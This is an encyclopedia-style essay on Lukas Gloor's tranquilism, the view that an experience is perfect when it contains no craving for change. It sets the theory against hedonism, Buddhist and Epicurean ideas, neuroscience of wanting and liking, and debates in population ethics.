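# Tranquilism: Lukas Gloor's craving-based theory of wellbeing

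## What tranquilism says about good and bad experiences

Tranquilism is a theory of wellbeing which holds that a moment of experience is perfect for the person having it when that person feels no need for it to be different. Suppose one person is absorbed in mending a bicycle and wants nothing else, while another is in the happiest hour of a long life. According to tranquilism, the two moments are equally good because neither person craves a change, although most people would say the second person is having the better experience. Pleasure matters in this theory only as a way of keeping cravings away.

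Lukas Gloor set out the theory in *Tranquilism* (2017), an essay for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Some of the ideas come from discussions between Gloor and Adriano Mannino, from 2011 to 2014, about population ethics, the part of ethics that compares populations of different sizes. A notice on the essay describes it as a draft for a peer-reviewed philosophy journal. Comments from the philosopher Simon Knutsson had convinced Gloor that it needed more work first, but Gloor posted it anyway so that people could discuss it. The notice was still there in August 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023), a survey of similar theories updated in 2024, cites only the web essay.

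Gloor presents tranquilism as a view about the value of experiences, not as a complete morality. It leaves room for other things to matter, such as whether people achieve their goals in life.

Tranquilism relies on the common philosophical distinction between instrumental and final value. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as a visit to the dentist is, and final value if it is good in itself, apart from any results. Hedonism, as Gloor defines it, places all experiences on one scale from unpleasant to pleasant, with a neutral stretch in the middle, and takes that scale to show how good or bad they are in themselves. On this view, people desire pleasure because it is good, not the other way round. Tranquilism's scale has moments with nothing wrong in them at the top and everything else some distance below, with no neutral stretch.

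### What counts as a craving

An experiential moment is a person's experience at one time, judged apart from the rest of that person's life. Under tranquilism, such a moment is as good as it can be for that person if and only if it contains no craving for change. This identifies only the perfect moments, so Gloor ranks the others with a further claim that a conscious state is bad if and only if it contains a craving, and worse the stronger the craving is. The essay gives no unit for measuring cravings and no rule for adding them up over a day or a lifetime.

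A craving is a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. It can start when a person thinks of an experience they would like to have, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or when they notice something bothersome in their present experience. The discomfort can be as slight as a tight shoe or as bad as an agony that the sufferer wants to end at any cost.

Much of what people ordinarily call wanting is not craving in this sense. A preference is a standing goal or disposition to choose, which people keep even while asleep. They can also be unsure whether a preference has been satisfied, such as a preference that a distant friend be well. A preference that becomes conscious and moves someone to act is a desire, and Gloor calls it a reflection-based desire if the person wants the thing because it serves considered goals. Wanting a university degree is usually a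 desire of this kind. The distinction lets tranquilism avoid the absurd conclusion that all ambition is suffering. A student can want the degree for four years without any moment being worse for it, as long as the wanting never becomes a felt need for the present to be different.

Gloor also holds that the content of a craving does not matter. Suppose a worker imagines a day at the beach and longs to be there, but forgets about it a minute later when a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation. The worker never got to the beach, yet nothing is wrong any more. Gloor concludes that the craving was bad because it existed, not because it went unfulfilled, so the distraction was as good a remedy as going to the beach would have been.

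The example doesn't cleanly separate tranquilism from hedonism. The conversation is enjoyable, so a hedonist can also say that the worker is doing fine, having swapped one pleasure for another. A better test would be a distraction that absorbs the worker without giving much pleasure, like a fiddly spreadsheet. A hedonist would then say that the beach was the better outcome, and Gloor would disagree. The original example shows that an unfulfilled longing stops being a problem for a person who no longer feels it, but not that fulfilling the longing would have added nothing.

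To compare the theories, suppose someone could rate the pleasure and the craving in a moment, each from 0 to 10 (this example is not Gloor's). Pleasure minus craving would then roughly measure the moment's value under hedonism, though a hedonist would subtract unpleasantness, which may not match craving exactly.

| Moment | Pleasure | Craving | Pleasure minus craving | Tranquilism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
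| Rapture | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Absorbed work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A fine dinner spent longing to be elsewhere | 7 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| A headache | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

A zero in the last column means perfect, not neutral. The two theories agree about the headache and that ridding the diner of the longing would add 3 points. They disagree about turning absorbed work into rapture, which is worth 5 points to the hedonist and nothing to the tranquilist. They also disagree about the dinner, which has the same total as the work on the hedonist's account. In real life the two ratings are linked, because intense pleasure tends to drive everything bothersome out of a person's mind. This is why Gloor gives it great instrumental value.

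### Pain that does not bother the patient

According to tranquilism, craving makes an experience bad, so a pain that the person does not mind is not bad. Neurologists have described patients who seem to have such pains after brain damage, a condition called pain asymbolia. Gloor cites it in support of tranquilism, provided that the literature describes it accurately.

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel reported the first case of pain asymbolia in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total since then at about 30. The best-known study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), describes six patients with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes the tests in detail. The researchers pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their calf muscles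 and pretended to slap them. The patients hardly flinched and did not complain, and some of them laughed. With three of the six, the researchers also measured the electric current at which a stimulus first became painful. The average was 5.1 milliamperes, against 3.9 for five healthy people, so the patients noticed pain at something like the normal level. But the gap between the first pain and intolerable pain was more than 600 percent larger than in the healthy group.

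Griffith and Kind do not think this is pain without suffering. They reread the original case reports and found the patients' statements much less clear than philosophers had assumed. When Schilder and Stengel asked one woman whether a prick on her left hand had hurt, she said that it did, but that she did not know what it was, and that maybe her heart hurt. Two of the ten patients in a 1931 paper remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they had not felt it. Two patients in a 1948 study kept denying that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding speech, so their answers about pain are hard to rely on.

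Duval and Klein (2025) reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* that, although the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous, some of the patients had no language problem and still called what they felt pain. They add that doctors may have misdiagnosed the few who never did. They also point to messier but far more common cases. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them. People in a state of depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself, can feel a pain as if it belonged to somebody else. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, adds patients who had a lobotomy for chronic pain. They reported pain as intense as before, and their reflexes were intact or even exaggerated, but the pain did not trouble them.

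The brain evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody had reproduced the 1988 finding in other patients with insula damage. It also describes a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides and still responded to pain emotionally. That counts against the insula as the explanation, but it doesn't weaken the morphine and lobotomy reports, which are probably enough to make it likely that people can feel pain without minding it.

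Whether this favours tranquilism over hedonism depends on what the patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, the philosopher who made asymbolia famous, thought that their pain had lost its painfulness. If so, a hedonist can agree with Gloor that nothing bad is going on, since the hedonist objects to pain for being unpleasant and this pain is not. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain why they also ignore threats. If the pain is as unpleasant as ever and only the caring has gone, the theories disagree, because the hedonist must call the moment bad and the tranquilist must call it fine. The tranquilist's verdict is far from obviously right, since a person who can no longer care about being hurt seems to have a further problem. (Gloor could answer that the problem lies in the injuries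 such a person will go on to suffer.) The clinical cases therefore support the modest claim that the bare sensation of pain is not what makes pain bad, but they do not settle whether craving or unpleasantness does.

### Apathetic depression and pleasant anticipation

A severely depressed person may lie in bed convinced that nothing could make a difference, with no intention of changing anything. This looks like a terrible state without craving. A single real case of such a state would refute tranquilism's claim that experiences are bad only when they contain a craving.

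Gloor answers that the depressed person lacks drive and hope, not craving. In his view, apathy keeps the person from acting on their feelings, but they still urgently want to feel better. Psychiatric research supports part of this. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationships between apathy, depression and anhedonia*, analysed questionnaires from 4,578 people and found that apathy and depression are separate conditions that often occur together. Of 218 apathetic people in their pooled sample of healthy adults, 33 had neither depression nor anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. Lack of initiative rose with depression (a correlation of 0.47), while emotional indifference fell slightly (−0.28). Lacking drive is therefore different from being miserable, as Gloor's answer requires. According to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, the psychiatric writer Marin has even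 argued that it is illogical to speak of someone "suffering" from apathy. But Zhao and colleagues measured motivation, mood and pleasure, and did not test the disputed claim that miserable people always feel a need for change.

Here Gloor uses a different kind of argument, that we would not call the apathetic person's state bad or depressed if they had no wish to feel different. This comes close to making the theory true by definition. If feeling bad is all the evidence needed for a craving, then no bad experience could ever count as lacking one, and "bad experiences contain cravings" means little more than that bad experiences feel bad. For the theory to be substantive, there must be a way to detect cravings that does not rely on the experience feeling bad. We could ask the person whether they would take a pill that lifted their mood, but a yes might express only a preference, and Gloor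 insists that preferences are not cravings.

In an endnote, Gloor rightly allows that someone with a different concept of suffering might say that suffering can occur without cravings. The claim that suffering always involves cravings is therefore open to counterexamples. One would be a person who reported flat, heavy misery but said, when questioned carefully, that they felt no pull towards anything else. Whether such people exist is an open question.

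Pleasant anticipation poses the opposite problem because it seems to be a craving but feels good. Readers of an early draft gave the example of a person planning a holiday, who enjoys picturing something she does not yet have. Gloor replies that imagining the trip has already put her in a holiday mood, so she has no need to replace her present feelings with those of the holiday. In his view, she is motivated by optimism about reaching a goal rather than a longing to escape the present.

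This is persuasive for many cases, but feeling good does not show that a person has no craving. Gloor's own example of a craving during a pleasant experience is a tight shoe on a comfortable evening, and the holiday planner may well be both delighted and impatient. Elaborated intrusion theory, which *An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders* summarises, makes the line harder to draw because it treats an addict's craving as the far end of a continuum with everyday desire. Both begin with a thought that seems to come from nowhere, which the mind then builds up, often with vivid sensory images. If the holiday planner and the smoker are doing the same thing to different degrees, a tranquilist probably has to say that much happy anticipation is slightly flawed. Gloor could accept that, since cravings come in degrees. A shared mechanism also does not prove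 that the two states feel alike. Gloor grants that introspection may differ between people, and that those who are driven by anticipation unusually often may find tranquilism less attractive.

### Buddhist and Epicurean roots

The term "craving" comes from Buddhism, where the Pāli word is *taṇhā*, which also means thirst. *Better to Be a Renunciant* (Fink, 2013) explains that satisfying this kind of desire fills a void. A cigarette relieves the smoker's craving, but it does not make the smoker better off than someone who never wanted one, just as recovering from an illness is no better than staying well. Ajantaival cites the philosopher Daniel Breyer's stronger claim that, in the Pāli tradition, wellbeing consists in the ending of *dukkha* (suffering or dissatisfaction), and other things are good for us only to the extent that they help end it.

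Breyer's version is very close to tranquilism. Fink's is less close, because he grants that eating and drinking are pleasant in their own right, beyond the relief of hunger and thirst. One can therefore accept the Buddhist case against craving and still think that pleasure adds something. Fink also separates craving from clinging (*upādāna*), the attachment to things one already has. Tranquilism does not treat clinging separately. By Gloor's definition, a person who clings to a happy moment is in a perfect state until the fear of losing it begins to bother them.

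The other source is Epicurus (341–270 BCE), who taught that pleasure is the goal of life and reaches its limit when all pain is gone. He thought happiness came from the absence of bodily pain and mental disturbance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005) explains that he placed a person free of both at the top of the scale. He called this state static pleasure, as opposed to "kinetic" pleasures such as the taste of good food, and held that a long period of it was no better than a short one. Gloor reads him as more or less a tranquilist and writes that any doubts about this vanish when one reads the texts in translation.

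Scholars disagree about Epicurus's distinction between static and kinetic pleasure, and Knutsson (2019) sets out four readings of it. Jeffrey Purinton's is the most helpful to Gloor. He reads Epicurus as saying that painlessness feels neither pleasant nor painful but is still the best condition there is, and that adding a bodily pleasure would feel good without being better. But even Purinton says elsewhere that a kinetic pleasure is worth choosing when it doesn't reduce tranquillity. John Cooper thinks Epicurus meant a single feeling of pleasure that arises in two kinds of circumstances, so the calm state is itself pleasant. Julia Annas takes static and kinetic pleasure to be different in kind, and Phillip Mitsis suggests that static pleasure may be what it feels like to hold the right beliefs about death and the gods.

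Voorhoeve (2021), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, pulls Epicurus further towards ordinary hedonism. On this account Epicurus held that pleasure always has positive value and that nothing is good in itself without it. Tranquillity is best because of the pleasures it brings, among them relief at being free of old fears and a sense of control over one's life. Konstan (2012), in *Epicurean Happiness*, comes down nearer to Gloor: the highest happiness is freedom from pain and distress, and sweet smells and the like are pure pleasures but unnecessary ones. A thesis on Epicurus and Plato, *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, goes the other way and argues that any painless feeling counted as the highest pleasure for Epicurus, everyday tastes included. (Some modern admirers of Epicurus use "Tranquilism" as a term of abuse for the view that he ranked calm above other pleasures. They do not mean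 Gloor's theory.)

On most of these readings, Epicurus and Gloor agree that nothing is better than an untroubled state but disagree about why. If Epicurus is a hedonist, he thinks this state is the greatest pleasure, whereas Gloor thinks it need not be a pleasure at all. Epicurus also held that pain is always bad in itself, so he would have to say that an asymbolic patient's pain is bad for her, provided that it is pain. Gloor would not count it as bad for her if she has no wish for it to stop.

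## Whether pleasure is better than contentment

Most people would choose an hour of joy over an hour of calm. A hedonist would agree with them, because neither hour contains suffering and the joyful one also contains something good. A tranquilist who calls the two hours equally good has to explain why the choice seems so easy.

### The case for pleasure

Hedonists rely mainly on introspection. Sinhababu argues in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that people can tell that pleasure is good by attending to their experience of it, just as they can tell that lemon yellow is bright. When the pleasure grows, they can tell that things have got better. Sinhababu admits in a footnote to occasional doubts about this, and responds to them by eating or drinking something nice and checking again.

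Sinhababu also argues for trusting introspection over other sources of moral belief. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women and nobody thinks the killings worth avenging. Moral disagreement on this scale suggests that most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. Introspection, however, gives people true beliefs about what they are seeing and hearing, and creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would probably have died out. In a passage Gloor quotes, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that we know pain and pleasure directly, so learning how they evolved should not make us doubt that pain is bad and pleasure is good.

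Behaviour also seems to suggest that pleasure is better than contentment, since people and animals go to a lot of trouble for pleasure. Gloor mentions people who put off eating all day, enduring hours of avoidable craving, so that they will enjoy a restaurant dinner more. A tranquilist has to say that they made their day worse, at least as far as their experiences go.

It is hard to believe that the best moments of a life, such as holding a newborn child or meeting a lost love after years apart, are no better for the person than being absorbed in a crossword.

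### Three in the morning

Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in bed at three in the morning. We aren't hot, cold or thirsty, and we don't need to get up soon. We learn that the most intense pleasure of our lives is available nearby, but to get it we would have to leave the blankets and walk through the cold for a minute. The pleasure would last two hours, and then we would go back to sleep and wake up with no memory of it.

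We might get out of bed for a pleasure because we have a considered goal of enjoying life as much as possible, or because imagining the pleasure sets off a craving. If neither applies, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

Forgetting does not fully explain this intuition, although people do value pleasures partly for the memories. If staying in bed meant two hours of agony that we would also forget, nobody would call it fine to stay just to avoid a minute of cold. Gloor has therefore found a real difference in how people think about pleasure and pain. A hedonist could still attribute this difference to intensity, because the worst agony may be much further from neutral than the greatest pleasure.

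The case is also awkward for tranquilism. The walk presumably involves some craving for warmth, and for a tranquilist the pleasure cannot improve a night that was already perfect. A tranquilist must therefore say that, as far as experience goes, the trip makes the night slightly worse, which is a much stronger claim than saying it's fine to stay. Many people who would stay in bed would still think that a friend who went had the better night.

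The example rests on a theory of motivation. Gloor thinks that people act either on reflection or on need, and that need-based motivation always comes from craving. When we act on need, we pursue a future pleasure because we have become dissatisfied with the present and want to escape it, not because the pleasure is good. Almost any escape will do, as it did for the worker who longed for the beach. Gloor calls the part of the brain that works this way a short-sighted "moment egoist".

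If Gloor is right about motivation, the hedonist can no longer argue that pleasure must be good because we seek it. But pleasure could still be good, because a theory of why people pursue something doesn't show whether they benefit from getting it. A child might practise the piano only to escape a nagging parent, and the music could still be good.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have studied the difference between pursuing something and enjoying it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking always went together. Like most of their field, they also believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that this belief oddly implies that addicts should enjoy their drugs more and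 need less of them, since drugs make the dopamine system more sensitive.

Experiments on rats changed the researchers' minds. To measure liking separately from wanting, they put a taste straight into a rat's mouth, so that it did not have to approach or choose anything, and watched for signs of liking such as licking the lips. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, removing up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and striatum, two reward areas of the brain, did not reduce the rats' liking for sweet tastes. Extra dopamine made rats run faster towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that it did not reliably make them like the rewards more. *Wanting what hurts* describes experiments in which stimulating cells in the amygdala with light made rats seek out something harmful.

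Not everyone accepts the split between wanting and liking. Rats lick in bursts when they drink freely, and *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* notes that a dopamine-blocking drug shortens these bursts just as diluting the sugar does, as if the rats enjoyed it less. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* responds that voluntary licking depends on wanting as well as liking. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of a reward explains both why an animal works for it and what the animal feels when it gets it. The evidence from humans is also more limited, and *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* calls it preliminary.

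If the split is real, it weakens the hedonist's argument from behaviour, because an animal can pursue something that it does not enjoy. It also suits Gloor's account of motivation. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge separates the urges that cues trigger from ordinary wanting with a goal in mind, which is close to Gloor's distinction between cravings and reflection-based desires. (The match is not exact, since a craving is conscious by definition and a rat's running speed does not show what the rat feels.)

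But the same experiments suggest that liking is more than relief from wanting, and a hedonist will say that liking is what matters. If a rat enjoys sugar it never wanted, measuring its dopamine will not tell us whether the sugar made its life better, which is what hedonists and tranquilists disagree about. Gloor agrees that neuroscience can answer only the empirical parts of the dispute.

### Pizza, potatoes and the best moments of a life

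Gloor accepts that pizza gives most people more pleasure than potatoes do, but people make that comparison from outside the two meals. Someone absorbed in eating potatoes is not comparing them with anything. If they do not long for a richer taste, they experience the meal as flawless, and Gloor thinks the extra pleasure of pizza is as irrelevant as a difference in endorphin levels.

Gloor finds support in a common reaction to John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Many people reply that nothing bothers the fool, so Mill is judging the fool's life by a standard the fool doesn't share. Gloor thinks the pizza lover makes the same mistake in judging the potatoes.

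The pleasure of eating pizza is part of the experience itself, unlike the fool's ignorance of philosophy or a person's endorphin levels. A hedonist can therefore agree to judge each meal by how it feels to the person eating it and still prefer the pizza. Gloor needs the further claim that a moment with no complaint in it could not be better. A child who has never tasted chocolate has no complaint about that either, but hedonists and tranquilists disagree about whether the child is missing something good. The example makes tranquilism easier to understand, but it gives a hedonist little reason to accept the theory.

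Gloor replies that examples like the newborn child and the reunion draw much of their appeal from life goals. If someone had faked the reunion, with false memories of the years apart, it would feel just as wonderful, but many people would find it much less worth having. Gloor concludes that, with life goals set aside, choosing between pleasure and contentment is more like choosing between pizza and potatoes, and that achieving one's goals may matter in a way that tranquilism does not cover.

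This is a good reply to anyone who treats life's best moments as proof of hedonism. If the fake reunion feels the same as the real one but is worth much less, then pleasure cannot account for all of the real one's value. However, Gloor claims only that the moment would lose a substantial part of its appeal, and the part that remains is enough for the hedonist's case.

Small pleasures avoid this complication because no life goals are involved. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe imagines being warm, full and hydrated, and then eating a delicious chocolate. He thinks the chocolate would surely make the experience more pleasant. Knutsson (2022) replies that the example doesn't tell us enough about the person. An undisturbed experience would have to be free of all 52 unpleasant feelings listed in an encyclopedia, from ache to vexation, and of dozens more that Knutsson adds, such as restlessness and feeling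 unappreciated. Someone who is warm and full may still be slightly bored, and the chocolate may only have removed the boredom. Gloor makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks that the states people report as neutral are often slightly negative, with a background of boredom or worry so familiar that they take it for the default.

This is probably true of a lot of everyday calm, and it should make us less confident that we have ever compared joy with real contentment. But it makes counterexamples almost impossible to find, because a defender can always reply that the calm was not completely undisturbed. Knutsson claims only to have raised reasonable doubt. Knutsson's thesis also differs from Gloor's, because it is that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one, and it leaves aside which experiences are more valuable. If Knutsson is right, hedonists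 should accept that no experience is better than contentment, and they would have much less reason to disagree with tranquilism.

Deep meditation may provide the best examples of calm with nothing wrong in it. Some meditators describe an equanimity that they clearly prefer to bliss, although it is not more pleasant. They feel no urge to spread it and no loss when it ends. Hedonists will find this hard to explain unless they call equanimity an unusual kind of pleasure.

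A preference for bliss over equanimity is a puzzle for tranquilists. On their view, if both states are free of craving, they are equally good, so a person should have no reason to prefer one for how it feels. A tranquilist could reply that bliss usually brings a slight craving for more bliss, and so is not perfect. The preference should then disappear when the craving does, but it might not.

Ranking experiences can also seem pointless to someone in deep equanimity, which challenges tranquilism as much as hedonism. But such a person may be a poor judge of what matters, since they may be calm enough to picture their friends dying without distress.

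### What introspection can show

"Pleasure is good" can mean that there is nothing wrong with pleasure and that people often want it, which a tranquilist can accept. It can also mean that more pleasure is always better, other things equal, and that anyone who does not value more of it is making a mistake. Sinhababu needs something like this stronger claim, but introspection probably could not establish it. Two people might enjoy a hot bath equally but disagree about how much trouble it is worth, and looking more closely at how the bath feels would not show who is right.

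Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, argues that even perfect knowledge of how pleasure feels would not be knowledge of its value. Some philosophers think that goodness is something over and above the natural world. In that case, knowing the feeling does not reveal the goodness, because the feeling is just another natural fact. Others think that goodness is itself a natural property, as water is H2O. Then we have to work out which property the word "good" picks out, and introspecting on pleasure does not tell us. (Carlsmith likes pleasure a lot and is attacking only this argument for hedonism.)

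Sinhababu takes the second view and identifies goodness with pleasure. To explain how we detect goodness, Sinhababu suggests that feelings such as hope and delight represent things as good by sharing the pleasant character of what they represent. Carlsmith asks for this sort of explanation, but Sinhababu only sketches it and leaves the defence for another time.

Tranquilists cannot simply welcome these doubts, because they also apply to the claim that suffering is bad. One reply is that suffering always matters to the person who suffers, whereas a lack of pleasure may not matter to anyone, as when someone reads quietly and does not mind the absence of ecstasy. This explains why someone might treat the two differently, but it does not answer Carlsmith. People's objection to agony is also just a fact about the world, and calling the agony bad takes a further judgment.

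Gloor does not believe in objective moral truths, so he can offer that judgment as one people may share on reflection. But a hedonist who gives up trying to prove hedonism can defend the value of pleasure in the same way.

### Pleasure as a wish for more

Gloor pictures a craving as an arrow pointing away from the current experience. Perhaps pleasure is an arrow pointing towards it, a felt wish for the moment to continue or grow stronger. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly proposed in 1979 that a pleasant experience is one that makes a person want it to go on. If a moment is bad because the person wants it to stop, it seems only fair to call a moment good because the person wants it to continue. This objection is serious because it relies on tranquilism's own explanation of why suffering is bad.

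Gloor answers that even if every pleasure were a satisfied craving, we would still have to decide whether creating a satisfied craving is better than preventing the craving. That is true, but it gives us no reason to favour prevention. We also have to decide whether an unsatisfied craving is bad, and Gloor settles that question by the sufferer's own attitude. A tranquilist therefore needs to explain why a person's rejection of a moment counts when their embrace of it does not. They might say that rejection presents a problem to solve, while nobody needs to do anything about a welcome moment. A hedonist will reply that things can be worth having even when nobody needs them.

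Gloor also argues that the description does not fit all happiness. It suits food and sex fairly well, but people who feel contented after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake to enjoy the feeling. Gloor suggests that all happy states have in common that they keep cravings away. States such as meditative calm do this without intense pleasure, by making cravings less likely to arise.

The sleeping pill is a good counterexample to the claim that all happiness is a wish for more, but it does not show that the happiness that fits this description has no value of its own. If a good meal includes a wish for it to continue and drugged contentment does not, someone who values that wish will agree with the hedonist that the meal is better.

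Wanting a moment to continue is different from wanting it to be more intense. A diner who wants the meal to get better wants a change, and if they feel this as a need, it is a craving. A diner who just wants the meal to go on is not dissatisfied with the present moment. Only this second wish is the opposite of craving, and Gloor's replies do not show that it is worthless.

Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, also starts from the link between pleasure and wanting. In Broi's sense, something has intrinsic value if its own nature is enough to make it valuable. A rare stamp fails this test because its value depends on how few others exist. Earlier philosophers argued that pleasure fails too, on the grounds that a pleasure is simply any experience that someone desires. Broi thinks they overlooked the obvious fact that pleasure has a feel of its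 own, and offers an argument that allows for it:

1. Pleasure, including its feel, is nothing more than a physical or functional state (a functional state is one that we define by its causes and effects).
2. This state is motivational by its nature.
3. At least part of the motivation is directed at the pleasure itself, as when a warm bath makes someone want to linger in it.
4. Pleasure is therefore, by its nature, something that the person wants.
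5. Nothing else in the nature of pleasure gives it value.
6. So any value that pleasure has depends on the person's attitude, and is not intrinsic.

Broi concludes that those who think pleasure is intrinsically valuable must either give up that view or deny that the feel of pleasure reduces to anything physical or functional. The second option would seem to make pleasure's value non-natural, which few ethicists would be happy to accept, though Broi thinks this option might turn out to be the best one.

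The fifth step looks weakest, because Broi allows that the state may have features besides its power to motivate and does not rule out that one of them could make pleasure valuable. The third step is also disputable. Peter Carruthers, for example, thinks that enjoying a dish is a way of representing it as good, so the motivation would be directed mainly at the food. Broi replies that people take painkillers to get rid of the headache itself, not the bodily damage it might represent.

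If the argument works, it refutes Sinhababu's view that pleasure is objectively good. It does not show that pleasure is worthless, because friends are valuable even though, as Broi points out, their value depends on our attitudes towards them. The argument also applies to displeasure, whose badness would then depend on the sufferer's attitude. Gloor could easily accept this, since tranquilism already explains the badness of an experience by the sufferer's need to change it. But on Broi's account, pleasure involves a wish for more of the same, and a tranquilist would still have to explain why that attitude does not make the moment better.

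## Death, new lives and suffering-focused ethics

A person in dreamless sleep has no cravings, and neither does someone who has died or was never born. Tranquilism's definition does not cover these cases, because it ranks moments of experience and these cases involve none. Gloor therefore calls applying the theory to non-existence a "straightforward extension" of the definition, not part of it. Hedonists have to make a similar addition. They usually give unconsciousness the same value as an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö pointed out in 1996 that this is a separate assumption.

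Gloor's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. No experience is good in itself. The best experiences simply have nothing wrong with them.
2. Leaving its effects aside, missing an experience is a loss only if the experience would have been good in itself.
3. So people who are unconscious, dead or unborn lose nothing by having no experiences.
4. Nothing bothers them either, so non-existence is as good as the best experience.

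The definition does not establish the first step, because it puts contentment at the top of the scale without placing non-existence on it. Someone could accept that contentment is as good as rapture and still think that both are much better than nothing. They could, for example, think that a contented afternoon is better than an afternoon under anaesthetic. Gloor rules this out by holding that contentment is good only in the sense that nothing is wrong with it, but that claim needs its own defence.

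### Epicurus on death

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because it is never present while we exist. Philosophers such as Jeff McMahan, Fred Feldman and Shelly Kagan object that something we never experience can still be bad for us if it deprives us of something good. Suppose a woman dies in her sleep at 40 and would otherwise have had 40 more happy years. A hedonist can hardly deny that she has lost something, since her lifetime total of pleasure minus pain is much lower than it would have been.

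Under tranquilism, this objection fails because the missing years, however happy, could at best have contained moments with nothing wrong in them for her, and there is nothing wrong in being dead either. Gloor concludes that Epicurus's position is consistent if we read him as a tranquilist.

But forty real years would have included headaches, boredom and grief, and tranquilism recognises no good experiences that could offset them. Taken alone, it therefore goes further than Epicurus and implies that an early death spared the woman a lot of suffering without making her worse off in any way. To avoid this conclusion, a tranquilist has to say that something besides experience matters. Ajantaival mentions frustrated preferences, violations of autonomy and ruined life projects as things that could make an early death bad. If the woman wanted to see her children grow up, her death frustrated that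 wish even though she never knew.

Gloor also applies the extension to birth, concluding that creating a happy being is never valuable in itself, while creating a being that suffers is bad. This resembles what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the claim that adding an unhappy life makes the world worse but adding a happy one is neutral. Tranquilism is harsher because it counts a new life as neutral only if that life contains no cravings at all, and every ordinary happy life contains thousands.

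### Other ways to give suffering priority

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over promoting happiness. Gloor stresses that people can hold such a view without accepting tranquilism. At least for severe suffering, most of these views reject offsetting, the idea that enough of a good can make up for a bad. Ajantaival illustrates the problem with offsetting by imagining a life that alternates between unbearable agony and bliss. If there is enough bliss, an offsetting view must rank this life above one that is completely untroubled.

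Minimalist views avoid this result by denying that there are any independent goods. Ajantaival divides them by whether anything outside a person's experience can affect how well their life goes. Under tranquilism and similar theories with Buddhist or Epicurean roots, only experience can. The meditator Roger Thisdell agrees, but he thinks that every experience contains some unpleasant "contraction", which ends only when experience itself stops. His view is bleaker than Gloor's, which allows for flawless conscious moments. Other minimalists think that things people may never notice can also affect their wellbeing. They might say, for example, that a lack of freedom makes a life worse and that complete freedom only removes that problem.

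In this part of Ajantaival's classification, the view closest to tranquilism is antifrustrationism, which Fehige defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). It says that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Suppose a pill makes you want a particular stamp, and the stamp comes free with the pill. According to Fehige, you are no better off than if you had received neither. Peter Singer once made a similar point by comparing a new preference to a debit in a ledger, where satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

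Fehige and Gloor disagree about whether a person has to feel something to be worse off. If a man's business partner secretly cheats him, he can be worse off immediately under Fehige's antifrustrationism, but under tranquilism he is worse off only once the cheating causes him a craving. Antifrustrationism also explains more easily why it is bad to kill someone who wants to live. Tranquilism better accounts for the wellbeing of creatures that can suffer but cannot form goals.

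Other philosophers accept that pleasure is good but deny that it can make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how someone could reach this position from premises that have nothing to do with craving. The premises are, roughly, that some torment is at least as bad as any number of mildly bad lives, and that adding enough mildly bad lives to any happy population would make the whole worse than nothing. Adding the torment instead would then also make the whole worse than nothing, so no amount of happiness could compensate for it.

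Both suppositions are open to doubt. Baker, a philosopher at Princeton, argues against views on which some lives cannot be outweighed by any number of others, by appealing to how good and bad lives seem to outweigh one another. But Mogensen's argument shows that a person can enjoy pizza more than potatoes, believe that the extra pleasure is a real good, and still put preventing torture first.

### A pinprick in paradise

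According to tranquilism, an empty world would be better than a world of ten billion blissful people in which one person will suffer a single pinprick. The empty world has no pinprick, and the absence of bliss is not a problem for anyone. If only experiences mattered, painlessly killing all ten billion people before the pinprick would also be an improvement. Gloor acknowledges that tranquilism has counterintuitive implications about both empty worlds and killing.

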